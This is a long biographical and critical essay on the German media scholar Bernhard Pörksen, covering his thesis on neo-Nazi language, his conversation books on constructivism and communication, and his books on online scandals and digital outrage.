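# Bernhard Pörksen: career, books and public commentary

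## From Hamburg to Tübingen: studies, journalism, the doctoral thesis and the professorship

Bernhard Pörksen (born 1969, Poerksen in English publications) is a German media scholar. He has held a chair in media studies at the University of Tübingen since 2008 and works on media scandals, the ethics of journalism and the effects of digital networks on public debate. Many Germans know him because he comments on current affairs in newspapers, on radio and on television, and has criticised the news magazine *Der Spiegel* in its own pages. His books also reach a general readership. *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Pörksen*, a text from the Medientage media conference, describes two of them as bestsellers: a volume of conversations with the physicist Heinz von Foerster, and a book with the communication psychologist Friedemann Schulz von Thun. The cultural centre DAI Heidelberg also attributes his reputation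 to his research on scandal and his analyses of digitalisation's effects on society.

Pörksen's first large research project was on the language of neo-Nazi leaflets. He came to it as a linguist with some newspaper experience.

### Studies, newspaper work and university posts

Pörksen studied German, journalism and biology in Hamburg, according to his University of Tübingen profile, *Prof Dr. Bernhard Pörksen*. Ivan Illich invited him to Pennsylvania State University as a visiting scholar. Illich was a priest and social critic whose best-known book, *Deschooling Society*, argued that compulsory schooling makes people dependent on institutions. Pörksen went to Pennsylvania for several research stays, according to *Bernhard Pörksen*, the Thomas Mann House's page on its former fellow.

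He trained as a journalist at the *Deutsches Allgemeines Sonntagsblatt*, a Protestant weekly from Hamburg. The University of Tübingen's English page calls this an internship, but it was a *Volontariat*, a paid newsroom apprenticeship that is the usual way into the profession. He also freelanced for dailies such as *Die Welt* and the left-wing *tageszeitung*, and for weeklies including *Die Zeit*. By about 2014, the university put his publications of all kinds at more than 200.

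In *Prof. Dr. Bernhard Pörksen*, the speaker agency London Speaker Bureau reports that he wrote his doctoral thesis from 1997 to 1999 with a scholarship from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP. After receiving his doctorate in 1999, he founded and ran a course unit in practical writing at the University of Greifswald, where he also lectured in communication and linguistics.

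Accounts of his next post differ. Tübingen's English page lists him as "Assistant Professor" in Hamburg and then, from 2002, as professor of journalism and communication science, which suggests a promotion. The two titles probably refer to the same job. In December 2007 a University of Hamburg press release still gave his rank as *Juniorprofessor* in the contact details, although its headline called him "Prof. Dr.". The London Speaker Bureau dates the junior professorship from 2002, when a federal reform had only just created the rank. A junior professor, for which the nearest English term is "assistant professor", teaches and does research independently, usually for up to six years, with no guarantee of a permanent post afterwards.

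In 2006 Pörksen was deputy professor for the chair of communication theory and media culture at the University of Münster. German universities appoint a deputy to a vacant chair while they look for a successor. The deputy lectures and examines students but has no claim to the post. In 2007 Pörksen completed his *Habilitation* in communication and media studies, a second qualification after the doctorate. Candidates submit another large thesis or a body of published work and lecture before the faculty. The *Habilitation* was traditionally the route to a full chair. The reformers of 2002 hoped the junior professorship would make it unnecessary, but many junior professors still completed one.

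The University of Tübingen appointed Pörksen professor of media studies in 2008. Between 2009 and 2011 he built up the university's Institute of Media Studies, first as a founding director and later as its head.

### The thesis on enemy images

The thesis appeared as a book in 2000 under the title *Die Konstruktion von Feindbildern* ("The Construction of Enemy Images"). According to its subtitle, it is a study of language use in neo-Nazi media. An enemy image (*Feindbild*) is a fixed hostile picture of a group, built up through language. The word "construction" refers to Pörksen's theoretical basis, constructivism, which holds that observers take part in producing what they know rather than simply copying a reality outside them. A constructivist will therefore ask how extremists construct their enemy and what words they use to do it.

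His main material was a set of leaflets and pamphlets from 1989 to 1993 by the Freundeskreis Freiheit für Deutschland ("Circle of Friends for Freedom for Germany"), a neo-Nazi group in Bochum. He checked them against a second collection of writings by other far-right groups from the same years. The Bochum group was a sensible choice because, as Pörksen explains in *Feindwörter* (1999), an article on "enemy words" that draws on the same leaflets, several well-known neo-Nazis belonged to it, a large circle of donors funded it, and its texts circulated throughout the neo-Nazi scene until the authorities banned the group in 1993.

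Outsiders who read these groups' leaflets stumble over words that are both inhuman and unfamiliar. Pörksen's article starts from this reaction, on the reasoning that the ideology is likely to show where the vocabulary departs from ordinary German. He collects such words and calls them *Feindwörter*. They all refer to the supposed enemy or the world around him, and they all serve to discredit and exclude. For each word, he examines its meaning in context, its frequency, how its parts fit together, which older images it draws on, and how newspapers outside the far right use it. He sorts the results under catchwords, neologisms and metaphors, three standard headings in the study of political language.

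Catchwords such as *Überfremdung* (roughly, swamping by foreigners) and *Volkstod* (death of the people) reduce decades of immigration to a single threat, and the leaflets print them in bold and in headlines. *Asylantenparteien* (asylum-seeker parties) covers every party in the federal parliament outside the far right. The word works because it groups these parties by their alleged attitude to foreigners and leaves out all their real disagreements over asylum law. The groups used other catchwords to answer accusations. When critics called them *ausländerfeindlich* (hostile to foreigners), they called anyone who took a foreigner's side *deutschfeindlich* (hostile to Germans). They even tried to take over the word for genocide, *Völkermord*, by using it to mean immigration into Germany, while many of the same authors denied the murder of the Jews.

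The new coinages often came out of a similar quarrel. In 1988 the Christian Democrat politician Heiner Geißler brought the phrase "multicultural society" into German debate as a favourable term. Far-right writers answered with *multikriminell*, which replaces the second half of *multikulturell* so that a small change of sound seems to reveal what the original "really" meant. Pörksen concedes that these writers showed a certain inventive talent. He also lists more than a dozen compounds that join asylum seekers to floods, avalanches and storms, all of which portray people as a natural disaster rather than as individuals.

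His most useful idea is the "implication chain" (*Implikationskette*), a series of metaphors from different fields in which something implied by one image supplies the next. One leaflet calls on readers to burn metastases, plague boils and pus blisters out of the German *Volkskörper*, the "body of the people". In Pörksen's analysis, the sentence first applies the image of a body to the people, which looks harmless. But a body can fall ill, so the writer can describe unwelcome people as diseases. Diseases call for treatment, and the treatment the leaflet proposes is burning them out. Each step seems to follow from the one before, so the demand to get rid of human beings looks like a medical necessity, although nobody has argued for it.

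The leaflet mentions no milder remedy to try first, and no doctor. Mussolini had presented himself as the surgeon of the state, but in the leaflet "we" are to do the burning, which makes every reader a possible agent. Pörksen traces the implications of other metaphors in the same way. If the country is a house, violence becomes tidying up. If the people is a living creature, immigrants can be parasites on it, and killing them becomes pest control. Pörksen holds that a German reader has to take the word "parasite" as a threat of extermination, because Hitler had called Jews parasites.

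The linguist Werner Holly, reviewing the book in *Medien & Kommunikationswissenschaft* (2002), found its method carefully argued and considered it a solid, readable and in a sense "classic" study of an important part of the political vocabulary. He also raised four objections, which he modestly presented as points for discussion with the author.

One of them concerns the audience. Pörksen says the texts are meant to persuade but circulate largely inside the group, and Holly could not see how both could be true, since insiders no longer need persuading. He suggested other purposes, such as confirming believers and keeping waverers in line, and other readers, such as sympathisers and newcomers. Pörksen's own examples support Holly. A group that keeps telling people not to vote for "asylum-seeker parties", and that answers its critics' vocabulary word for word, is writing at least partly for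 outsiders.

Holly also thought the approach slightly old-fashioned. It deals with finished texts and hardly mentions the wider process of communication, in which one leaflet can address several audiences and readers can interpret it differently. This is the most serious limit on what the thesis can establish. An implication chain shows how a sentence could lead a reader from "body" to "burn out", but analysing leaflets cannot show whether anyone in Bochum or elsewhere made that connection. The complaint that single words lack "embedding", because the book ignores newer research on the mental frames that connect them, seems less damaging. The implication chain already tries to connect words, though only within metaphor.

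Holly's last objection concerns Pörksen's constructivism. Pörksen wanted to observe without criticising. Holly found the constructivist attitude convincing for texts that proclaim "truth" so uncritically, but he did not believe that Pörksen had refrained from criticism. He argued that any analysis of this kind criticises, and that Pörksen's disgust is plain from his opening pages. Holly is right about this. In the 1999 article, Pörksen openly calls his collection a critique of language and wants to draw attention to its inhuman potential.

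### Books written with students

The writing course at Greifswald was an early sign of an interest that Pörksen kept up in Hamburg and Tübingen, where he turned seminars into book projects. The University of Tübingen lists five books that he wrote with students. *Medienmenschen* ("media people", 2007) is about the staging of reality, and *Die gehetzte Politik* ("hounded politics", 2013) is about the new power of media and markets over politicians. The students worked on subjects that Pörksen was also researching.

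The purpose was to train journalists. University journalism courses have long struggled to connect theory to the work of journalists, while purely practical training could just as well take place in a newsroom. A seminar that has to deliver a manuscript to a publisher must combine the two, and its members leave with a publication. Pörksen also proposed ways to combine theory and practice in journalism training in the journal *Journalism Practice*. Tübingen gave *Die gehetzte Politik* its Studium Professionale prize in 2013, which he shared with the students.

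### Prizes and fellowships

Pörksen received his first national honour, for teaching, in 2008, when the jury of the magazine *Unicum Beruf* named him Professor of the Year in the humanities, social and cultural sciences. The annual award is for the professors who do most for their students' working future, according to UNICUM (2007). He had come second in the same category in 2007, when there were more than 700 nominees across all subjects. The University of Hamburg reported that the 2007 jury praised him for linking academic training with professional qualification and for preparing his students outstandingly well for their careers.

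In 2013 *The Unleashed Scandal*, his book with the media scholar Hanne Detel, received a distinction in the programme Geisteswissenschaften International, which pays for English translations of outstanding German works in the humanities and social sciences. The University of Konstanz's *Prize for the Support of Translations of Works in the Humanities* lists the programme's four backers as the German book trade association, the authors' collecting society VG Wort, the Foreign Office and the Fritz Thyssen Foundation. According to an announcement on the science news service idw, the funding makes it easier to find an English-language publisher. The English edition came out in 2014. Of his honours, this one most plainly rewards a piece of scholarship, while the later prizes lean towards his public role.

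Pörksen was a fellow at the Thomas Mann House, the novelist's former home in Los Angeles, from June to September 2021, according to the house, though lists often give 2020 or 2020/2021. He worked there on a concept of media literacy. He assumed that the internet has opened up public communication and that platform monopolies are closing it again, which leaves schools and universities with an educational task that hardly anyone has yet thought through.

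Also in 2021, he and Schulz von Thun won the prize of Gegen Vergessen – Für Demokratie ("Against Forgetting – For Democracy"), an association for remembrance and political education. The ceremony was delayed, and *Heft 112 / 2022* (2022), an issue of the association's members' magazine, announced it for 19 November 2022 in Frankfurt. The magazine introduced Pörksen through his analysis of digital outrage and his ideal of media maturity, the ability to judge and publish information responsibly. In an essay in the same issue on the dangers to parliamentary democracy, the association's chairman, the jurist Andreas Voßkuhle, counts the rise of constructivism among the reasons why citizens are losing a shared perception of reality. He does not mention Pörksen, but the charge is a challenge to the theoretical books of Pörksen, who has spent much of his career explaining constructivism to a wider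 public.

Pörksen received the Erich Fromm Prize in Stuttgart on 23 March 2024, the birthday of the social psychologist Erich Fromm. The €10,000 prize honours people who uphold humanistic thought and action. According to the International Erich Fromm Society's *Erich-Fromm-Prize 2024 to Prof. Dr. Bernhard Pörksen*, the five-member jury recalled Fromm's conviction that real democracy depends on well-informed citizens, and saw the same concern in Pörksen's call for "editorial competence" for all. The society's longer statement, *Erich Fromm Prize 2023 to Prof. Dr. Bernhard Pörksen* (the year in the heading is a mistake), concedes that his "editorial society", in which everyone learns the working rules of good journalism, is still a vision.

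Pörksen was a fellow at a research institute in Hamburg from September 2024 to March 2025, according to THE NEW INSTITUTE's *Bernhard Pörksen*. He planned to work there on outrage in the digital age, media literacy, and whether models from the psychology of conversation can calm public conflicts.

Pörksen's most recent award came from his own employer, the University of Tübingen, which gave him its prize for science communication in February 2026. The university founded the prize in 2021 to encourage researchers to explain their work in public. In its press release, *Universität Tübingen zeichnet drei Forschende für herausragende Wissenschaftskommunikation aus* (2026), jury head Monique Scheer said that he makes complex processes of communication easy to understand and offers orientation in an increasingly polarised public. According to the university's *Excellence Strategy* page, the prize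 honours work from the previous calendar year, and in 2025 Pörksen had published *Zuhören*, a book on listening. He shared the €10,000 with Rolf Frankenberger, who studies the extreme right, the field in which Pörksen wrote his thesis.

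## Books written as conversations: von Foerster, Maturana, Weizenbaum and Schulz von Thun

Several of Pörksen's best-known books are edited conversations. He questions an older thinker, sometimes over several weeks, and arranges the talk by subject. He began while still working on his thesis, with a series of interviews about constructivism in the journal *Communicatio Socialis*. A later volume, *The Certainty of Uncertainty*, collects conversations with eight constructivist thinkers. *Constructivism Revisited*, a friendly review, calls the eight his "victims".

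There is some truth in the joke, because Pörksen often contradicts his partners. He asks for definitions, counters the theory with everyday experience, restates the answer in plainer words and then objects to the restatement. But his questions are a poor guide to his own opinions, because he tends to argue for whatever his partner leaves out. In 1998 he told the physicist Heinz von Foerster that calling a human being any kind of machine already suggests that people are calculable. In an interview from the same year, he defended machine metaphors when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked them.

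### Von Foerster on truth and responsibility

Von Foerster (1911–2002) came from a Viennese family with a Jewish grandfather and survived the Nazi years undetected, working as a physicist in Berlin. In the United States he joined the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In *Die Entdeckung des Möglichen*, a portrait of him, Poerksen (1998) explains von Foerster's main contribution by pointing out that one needs a brain to understand a brain. A theory of the brain therefore has to account for the theorist too, and von Foerster's "second-order cybernetics" studies observers together with what they observe.

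Von Foerster and Pörksen's book, *Wahrheit ist die Erfindung eines Lügners* ("Truth Is the Invention of a Liar"), came out in 1998. Its main claim is that people invent the world they perceive rather than discover it. In his review of the book, *Konstruktivismus ist die Erfindung eines Kritikers*, the sociologist Ottermann (2005) sets out the usual constructivist argument for this claim. To know that an idea matches the outside world, we would have to compare the two directly, but we can't because we only meet the world through our own senses and concepts.

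Von Foerster argues that every description is made by someone. An observer who left all personal qualities out of a report, as objectivity seems to demand, would have no eyes, ears or language to report with. He thinks people who say "I say it because it is so" are hiding behind reality. His moral conclusion is that they should accept that it is so because they say it, and answer for what they have said.

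He would also like to get rid of the word "truth" because, he argues, anyone who claims to have the truth turns those who disagree into liars. He blames the idea for the Crusades and the Inquisition. The title makes the same point as a joke. If nobody lied, everything people said would be true and nobody would need a word for it. Ottermann makes the good objection that the opposite of a true statement is a false one, and that people can say false things honestly. Someone who claims the truth is therefore only calling opponents mistaken, which is a much milder charge than calling them liars.

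The passage on natural laws, published in advance in a journal as *Die Naturgesetze können von uns geschrieben werden* (Pörksen, 1998), shows how the conversation works. Von Foerster says that laws of nature are inventions, "but we know that already". Pörksen replies that we know nothing of the kind. Von Foerster then gives the example of the planet Mercury, which does not appear where Newton's laws predict. He points out that when someone steals an apple, the courts punish the thief and not the lawmaker, and asks whether Newton or Mercury should go to prison.

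Pörksen objects that this confuses legal rules, which set out what people ought to do and which people break, with laws of nature, which describe what always happens, such as apples falling. He adds that if every law that someone breaks had to go, one could abolish any ban on crime by pointing out that the crime occurs. Von Foerster grants this and explains that his own point comes from having lived under a regime whose laws made murder legal. He wanted people to ask who had written those laws. Pörksen then suggests that "invention" is a badly chosen word, since von Foerster cares about the lawmaker's responsibility and not about whether the law matches reality. Von Foerster agrees that he is not an anti-realist.

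By the end of the exchange, the startling claim has narrowed to a sensible one. The Mercury example even counts against the startling version. People wrote both Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, which gets Mercury's orbit right. But physicists replaced Newton's theory because its predictions didn't match the planet's actual positions, which nobody had invented.

Von Foerster's other favourite idea is the distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an inner state that changes as it runs, so entering A three times might produce 1, then 4, then 1 again. With an alphabet of only four letters, he says, the number of possible machines far exceeds the age of the world in microseconds, so no tester can find the rule. He calls the problem unsolvable in principle, though the figure only shows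 that trying every possibility would take too long. In his view, people are non-trivial, and schools try to trivialise them, so that a child stops answering "green" when asked what two times two is.

Pörksen points out that people nevertheless keep appointments. Von Foerster answers with the example of a pocket calculator. If someone enters any positive number and keeps pressing the square-root key, the display settles at 1, because each press halves the exponent and raising a number to a power close to zero gives a result close to 1. Similarly, people who constantly react to one another settle into stable habits such as a common language. He thinks that we can predict these habits but never explain them, which is an odd conclusion to draw from the calculator example because its result is easy to explain.

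### Maturana and "discursive constructivism"

*From Being to Doing* (English edition 2004) is a book of conversations with Humberto Maturana, a Chilean neurobiologist who had worked at von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois. Maturana came to constructivism through biology. He and his colleague Francisco Varela coined the term "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, for the way a living cell keeps making its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The surroundings can trigger a change in such a system, but the system's own structure determines what the change will be. On this view, a teacher cannot put knowledge into a pupil, but can only prompt the pupil to do something with it.

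Maturana often illustrated this with a frog whose eye a surgeon has rotated by 180 degrees. When a fly appears above it, the frog shoots its tongue downwards and never learns to correct the error. We see the frog miss the fly, but Maturana argued that the frog's nervous system has no access to a fly "out there" and only links activity in the retina to movements of the tongue. A realist will reply that the frog still goes hungry, and that we can only tell this story because we know where the fly is.

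This difficulty concerns the foundations of the theory. Ottermann calls it a fallacy to use brain research to show that nobody can know the outside world, because if that were true, the research would not count as knowledge either. He also notes that von Foerster talks about his own life as a realist would, describing how external danger and general hardship put him under pressure.

Pörksen's own position is more cautious. In his portrait of von Foerster he had already warned that ideas directed against dogma can become a new dogma, and he described how New Age writers and management consultants were adopting constructivist vocabulary. His book *The Creation of Reality* (English edition 2011) proposes a "discursive constructivism", which uses scepticism and relativism as a corrective when people in a debate have become too certain of their views. What a constructivist should say therefore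 depends on what everyone else takes for granted. Pörksen explicitly declines to offer a new doctrine of salvation. *How Constructivist Philosophy Enriches Journalism Research*, a favourable review, praises the book for combining arguments about knowledge with practical advice for journalists.

Opponents have accused constructivism of legitimising deceit and lies. The media scholar Haarkötter makes a more careful objection in *Konstruktivismus oder „Neuer Realismus“?* (2017), which names Pörksen. He argues that the concept of truth requires an external reality to check statements against, and that constructivists, lacking one, either call truth provisional or, like Pörksen, give it up. In his view, journalism cannot give up truth, because its claim to report the truth is part of its purpose and even has a basis in law. Haarkötter adds that Pörksen attacks a "naive realism" that no serious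 philosopher holds. He also finds it self-contradictory for a constructivist to prescribe constructivism as a basis for training journalists.

Pörksen had put the moral side of this objection to von Foerster himself. He said that people often act responsibly because something is objectively the case, for example because the destruction of nature really is advancing and somebody has to do something. Giving up objective reality, he argued, could just as easily excuse indifference. Von Foerster found this reading possible but unappealing, and thought that people could decide between the two attitudes only by choosing one.

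As a theorist, Pörksen replies that he never meant scepticism to replace knowledge. He places constructivism between naive realism and solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. The title of his interview with the psychotherapist Paul Watzlawick, *Wir können von der Wirklichkeit nur wissen, was sie nicht ist* ("We can know of reality only what it is not"), suggests how this middle position could work. A false report can be refuted, even if no report can be proved finally true. But something other than the report has to refute it, and realists claim little more than that. Discursive constructivism works as a habit for reporters, who do well to ask who is observing and from where, but it does not explain why the statement that a minister took a bribe is false when he took none.

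### Weizenbaum on the image of the human being

Pörksen had known Weizenbaum since his youth, when Weizenbaum was a frequent guest at his parents' house. Weizenbaum (1923–2008) had fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish family and became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he later became one of the sharpest critics of his field. Pörksen's interview with him dates from 1998 and appeared in German in 2000. The English version, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2023.

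Pörksen first asks which idea came earlier in AI research, the human being as the model for the machine or the machine as a superior successor. Weizenbaum says that both were there from the start and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held both. Minsky called the brain a "meat machine". Weizenbaum points out that English has two words for the German *Fleisch*, "flesh" for what is alive and "meat" for what is dead and can be fried or burned. Minsky also thought human beings were poorly engineered because they forget things, need sleep and die. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further and hoped to copy human minds into robots.

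Pörksen asks whether anyone should take this seriously when so much of it sounds absurd. Weizenbaum separates the forecasts from the picture of human beings behind them. He sees little point in arguing about whether such machines are possible and expects them only after many generations, if at all. That expectation now looks wrong, but his criticism does not depend on it. He objects to the belief that every aspect of life is computable, because people are adopting it now, whatever the machines can do. He also rejects the comforting idea that humans are special because of what computers still fail at, since that argument already makes the machine the measure of human dignity.

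Pörksen and Weizenbaum disagree most openly about metaphor. Weizenbaum recalls that the Nazis portrayed Jews as vermin and says that the metaphor of the meat machine works in a similar way, since nobody has to respect vermin or a meat machine. He had even accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". Pörksen says he does not understand the purpose of this comparison and asks what racial mania could have in common with the fantasies of an AI professor. Weizenbaum answers that both degrade actual human beings and dream of a perfect new one. He admits that his history as a German Jew draws him to the analogy.

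In the thesis he was writing at the time, Pörksen makes much the same point about animal metaphors when he analyses talk of parasites and pest control. Yet he resists extending it to comparisons with machines, saying that people have long called the heart a pump and speak of blowing a fuse. Weizenbaum then narrows his claim. He has nothing against the comparison, because all understanding works by analogy and information processing is a useful model for some purposes. He objects to the words "nothing other than", which he would like to strike out of every scientific text. The meaning of a hand on someone's shoulder depends on whether that person is a young man who has just quarrelled with his girlfriend or a wanted criminal in a station waiting room.

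This is a better argument than the comparison with the Nazis. Under it, researchers can model the brain however they like, as long as they don't claim the model is complete. The Nazis' vermin metaphors had their effect in a state that was already persecuting people. Weizenbaum shows that calling people machines could make cruelty easier, but he gives no example of this happening.

### Schulz von Thun: four sides and a square

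Von Foerster liked to say that the listener determines the meaning of a statement. When he presented this idea at a congress, a friend in the audience shouted that it was nonsense. "You see," von Foerster replied, "the listener determines the meaning." Friedemann Schulz von Thun, a psychologist from Hamburg, had built a practical method on a similar idea. His four-sides model, published in 1981 and taught in many German schools, extends Watzlawick's distinction between the content of a message and the relationship it expresses.

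In Schulz von Thun's model, every message has four sides: factual content, something the speaker reveals about himself, a hint about the relationship, and an appeal. In his standard example, a passenger tells the driver, "The light is green." The factual content is the colour of the light. The remark may also reveal that the passenger is in a hurry, imply that the driver needs help, and ask her to go. Listeners have an ear for each side. If the driver listens mainly with the relationship ear, she will answer, "Are you driving or am I?", and the two will quarrel over the implication that she needs help.

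Pörksen and Schulz von Thun discuss this and other models in *Kommunikation als Lebenskunst* (2014), which Routledge published in English in 2026 as *Communication as an Art of Living*. Pörksen again asks the questions. The book is based on humanistic psychology and describes the good life as an "art of finding out", in which each person has to discover what suits them and combine it with a task that reaches beyond the self.

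*Die Kunst des Miteinander-Redens* ("The Art of Talking with Each Other", 2020) takes the models into politics. The most useful one there is the values and development square. It starts from the idea that a virtue needs a counter-virtue to keep it healthy. Thrift without generosity turns into meanness, and generosity without thrift turns into waste. The German dispute over refugees after 2015 fits the pattern:

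| | Those who favoured admission | Those who favoured limits |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Helping people in danger | Watching what towns and schools can manage |
| The same virtue, exaggerated | Ignoring every limit | Shutting out people in need |

The quarrel escalates when each camp sees only the exaggeration diagonally opposite its own virtue. Supporters of admission see only hard-heartedness, at the bottom right of the square, and supporters of limits see only naivety, at the bottom left. Each side then defends its own virtue more loudly and moves closer to the other's caricature of it. Using the square, a speaker could instead start by naming the value the opponent is protecting, and then argue about whether he is overdoing it. The square also shows each camp what it should learn, which is the virtue diagonally opposite its own typical exaggeration.

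The values square suits disputes in which each side defends something good. It is little help when the question is whether a claim is true. The argument over whether the climate is warming, for example, is not a conflict between two virtues, and drawing a square for it gives the person who is wrong too much credit.

Pörksen and Schulz von Thun combine empathy with a readiness to confront: one should try to understand how the other person arrived at a view, then say clearly where one disagrees. They want to apply this even to conspiracy theorists and people with extreme opinions, but they accept that there are red lines. Their approach suggests that a speaker crosses one by denying other people's dignity or calling for violence against them, because empathy and argument both assume that the other person's dignity counts. The leaflets in Pörksen's thesis, which demand that people be burned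 out of the national body, are well past that point. A voter who repeats a phrase from one of them may not be, and most of the difficulty in practice is telling whether a speaker has crossed the line or is only repeating such a phrase.

### *Zuhören*

*Zuhören* ("Listening", 2025) grew out of the same interests, though it is not a dialogue. Pörksen distinguishes between listening with the "I-ear", which means checking what one hears against one's own opinions, and listening with the "you-ear", which means asking in what kind of world the other person's words would make sense. He works through cases in which listening succeeded or failed, and does not present it as a technique that can be learned quickly.

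The Odenwaldschule was a progressive boarding school in Hesse with an excellent reputation. Gerold Becker, its headmaster from 1972 to 1985, and other teachers sexually abused pupils. Former pupils wrote to the school in 1998, and in November 1999 the *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported their accusations. Hardly any other newspaper took up the story, and prosecutors dropped the case because too much time had passed. Most of what later shocked the country had therefore been in print for ten years when it finally reacted in 2010, after reports of abuse at a Jesuit school in Berlin had made people more willing to believe such accusations.

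The case supports Pörksen's view that information alone achieves little if nobody is ready to hear it. Readers had to stop believing in a humane school run by a charismatic reformer, and many preferred to keep believing in it. But the case is harder to reconcile with the you-ear, because Becker's friends and admirers listened to him with great sympathy and found his world entirely plausible. Besides sympathetic listeners, the former pupils needed people who would find out whether the accusations were true and say so.

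## Books on scandal and the networked public: "The Unleashed Scandal" and "Digital Fever"

In *Der entfesselte Skandal* (in English *The Unleashed Scandal*, 2014), Pörksen and Detel (2012) argue that anyone can now start a scandal or become the victim of one, and that nobody can control a scandal once it is online.

Hanne Detel is a professor at Kempten University of Applied Sciences in Bavaria. She and Pörksen did not sign individual chapters, so it is impossible to say who wrote which. Detel later pursued one of the book's themes herself. A chapter on a mobile-phone film from Hong Kong discusses the "democratisation of celebrity", and in 2017 she published *Netzprominenz*, a monograph on how people become famous online, stay famous and make money from it. Her list of publications, *Publikationen und Vorträge*, also includes a joint essay with Pörksen on the "eternal present of data", another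 theme from the scandal book.

### The old scandal and the new one

In *Die Empörungsgesellschaft* ("The Outrage Society", 2013), Pörksen describes the older kind of scandal as a fixed sequence. Somebody breaks a norm, and an informant tells the press or reporters find out for themselves. Editors then decide whether to publish, and the public can get angry only if they do. Editors mostly chose prominent people, because a minister has more status to lose than a shop assistant.

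In an unleashed scandal, the public no longer has to wait for editors. In 2010 a few bloggers found a radio interview with Germany's federal president, Horst Köhler, that had attracted little notice. They read it as a justification of wars for economic ends, which the constitution forbids, and alerted newsrooms by email and Twitter. Köhler resigned soon afterwards. Pörksen calls this process "gateblowing", a play on "gatekeeping", the journalist's job of deciding what reaches the public. A single link or phone video can bypass that control, and people often publish material before checking it, or never check it.

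The victims still include presidents, but now also students, office workers and humiliated husbands whom no editor would once have considered worth a story. Some did something wrong, some were careless, and some did nothing at all.

Pörksen and Detel attribute the loss of control partly to people's motives and mistakes. Some misjudge what a device can do, some want revenge and some want fame. But all their cases involve damage to context. A remark belongs to a place, a moment, a small audience and a culture with its own rules. A digital copy can cross all four boundaries at once, and since anyone can make another copy, withdrawing the first achieves little. Waiting for people to forget used to be a sensible tactic, but it stops working when a search engine brings the material back years later.

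Pörksen thinks the press still matters. In the 2013 essay he says outrage confined to the internet usually fizzles out, and that forcing a politician to resign still takes newspapers and broadcasters. Even the bloggers in the Köhler case needed newsrooms to take up the story. This makes the theory more believable, but also less radical than the book's subtitle, "The End of Control in the Digital Age".

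### A minister and a student

In February 2011, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that a law professor had found copied passages in the doctoral thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the defence minister and one of Germany's most popular politicians. At first this was a traditional scandal, broken by a newspaper. Guttenberg called the accusation absurd. Within a day or so, an anonymous doctoral student had set up GuttenPlag, a public wiki where volunteers compared the thesis with possible sources. They eventually reported plagiarism on 371 of its 393 pages.

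Pörksen and Detel discuss this under the heading "the organisation of self-organisation". Nobody directed the volunteers, but the wiki divided a huge job into single pages that some strangers could work on and others could check. A striped graphic showed which pages contained copied text, so people who would never read a legal thesis could see the extent of the copying at a glance.

The usual defence also failed because the wiki's volunteers kept publishing evidence. Chancellor Angela Merkel said that she had appointed a minister and not an academic assistant, and Guttenberg retreated from denial to admitting mistakes, but new evidence continued to appear. Scandal researchers use the term "second-order transgression" for a new offence, typically a lie, committed while trying to contain the first. Guttenberg's denials did him at least as much harm as the plagiarism itself. He resigned on 1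 March, two weeks after the first report. Meanwhile, his admirers flooded critical newsrooms with protest mail, which Pörksen describes as outrage of the second order, or anger at other people's anger.

In April 2008, supporters of Tibet and a larger group of Chinese counter-demonstrators faced each other on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. Wang Qianyuan, a first-year student from Qingdao, stood between them and tried to get them to talk. Soon a picture of her with the word "traitor" across her forehead was circulating on Chinese websites. Users published her parents' address, and her parents went into hiding.

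All the boundaries broke down in this case. Wang was speaking to people on a lawn, and within hours an audience on another continent was judging her by other rules. Many Americans would call what she did mediation, while her pursuers called it treason, so no apology could have satisfied both. Western newspapers then treated the hunt as the real scandal, which Pörksen and Detel call the "scandalisation of the scandalisation". The coverage brought Wang sympathy and made her name known to even more people.

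The two cases are too different to fit easily under one concept. Guttenberg broke a rule that he himself accepted, and the volunteers proved it, whereas Wang was persecuted without having broken any rule that her university would recognise. If both are "scandals", the word covers holding a minister to account as well as terrorising a family. "The Unleashed Scandal" should have identified the violated norm in each case and who held it.

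In a 2015 review of *The Unleashed Scandal*, Peraica does not consider it a theoretical book and sees its main value in convincing stories that would make anyone think twice before uploading something. That seems fair, but the stories are also a biased sample, because they all involve material that spread out of control, and nobody collects the embarrassing videos that few people watched. The book therefore shows that an unknown person can lose control completely, but not how often this happens. Control also has not ended for everyone. Governments were extending their supervision of the internet in the same years, with China far ahead, and a book with two Chinese cases should have given this more attention.

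### Five crises

In *Die große Gereiztheit* (2018), Pörksen moves from single scandals to the mood of the whole public. The title means "the great irritability" and comes from a chapter in Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*. In that chapter, set shortly before the First World War, the patients of a Swiss sanatorium start quarrelling because the nervousness of the outside world has reached them, though they think they have left that world behind. An expanded English translation, *Digital Fever*, came out in 2022.

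Pörksen blames this mood on what he calls "indiscreet media". They make it easy to publish private things, and they are also indiscreet in an older sense of "discrete", meaning separate, because they merge areas of life that used to be apart, such as here and there, past and present, or what children see and what adults see. He admits that people have announced a new epoch with every medium since writing. He does so again because paper and film decayed or vanished into libraries, which gave people a "grace of forgetting", whereas a digital file can reach anyone at any time.

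His opening example is from Berlin, where in January 2016 Lisa, a 13-year-old girl from a Russian-German family, stayed away from home for 30 hours because she was afraid of a meeting between her parents and her school. She then told her mother that three foreign-looking men had abducted and raped her. Two days later, a rumour was spreading on Facebook and Twitter that politicians and the media were covering up the crime. The next day, angry people gathered at a refugee hostel, where windows were broken and a security guard was hurt. Russia's most popular television channel took up the story, and translated clips drew millions of clicks. About 700 people demonstrated at the Chancellery. On 26 January the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused the German authorities of failing to pursue the case out of political correctness, which his German counterpart sharply denied. A few days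 later, prosecutors announced that the girl had made the story up, although investigators had found an earlier, separate offence against her.

Pörksen is right that a family lie could hardly have reached two foreign ministers in a fortnight without the internet. But much of what he describes as an effect of digital networks depended on a national television channel, which turned a local rumour into a campaign, and on a government that made use of it.

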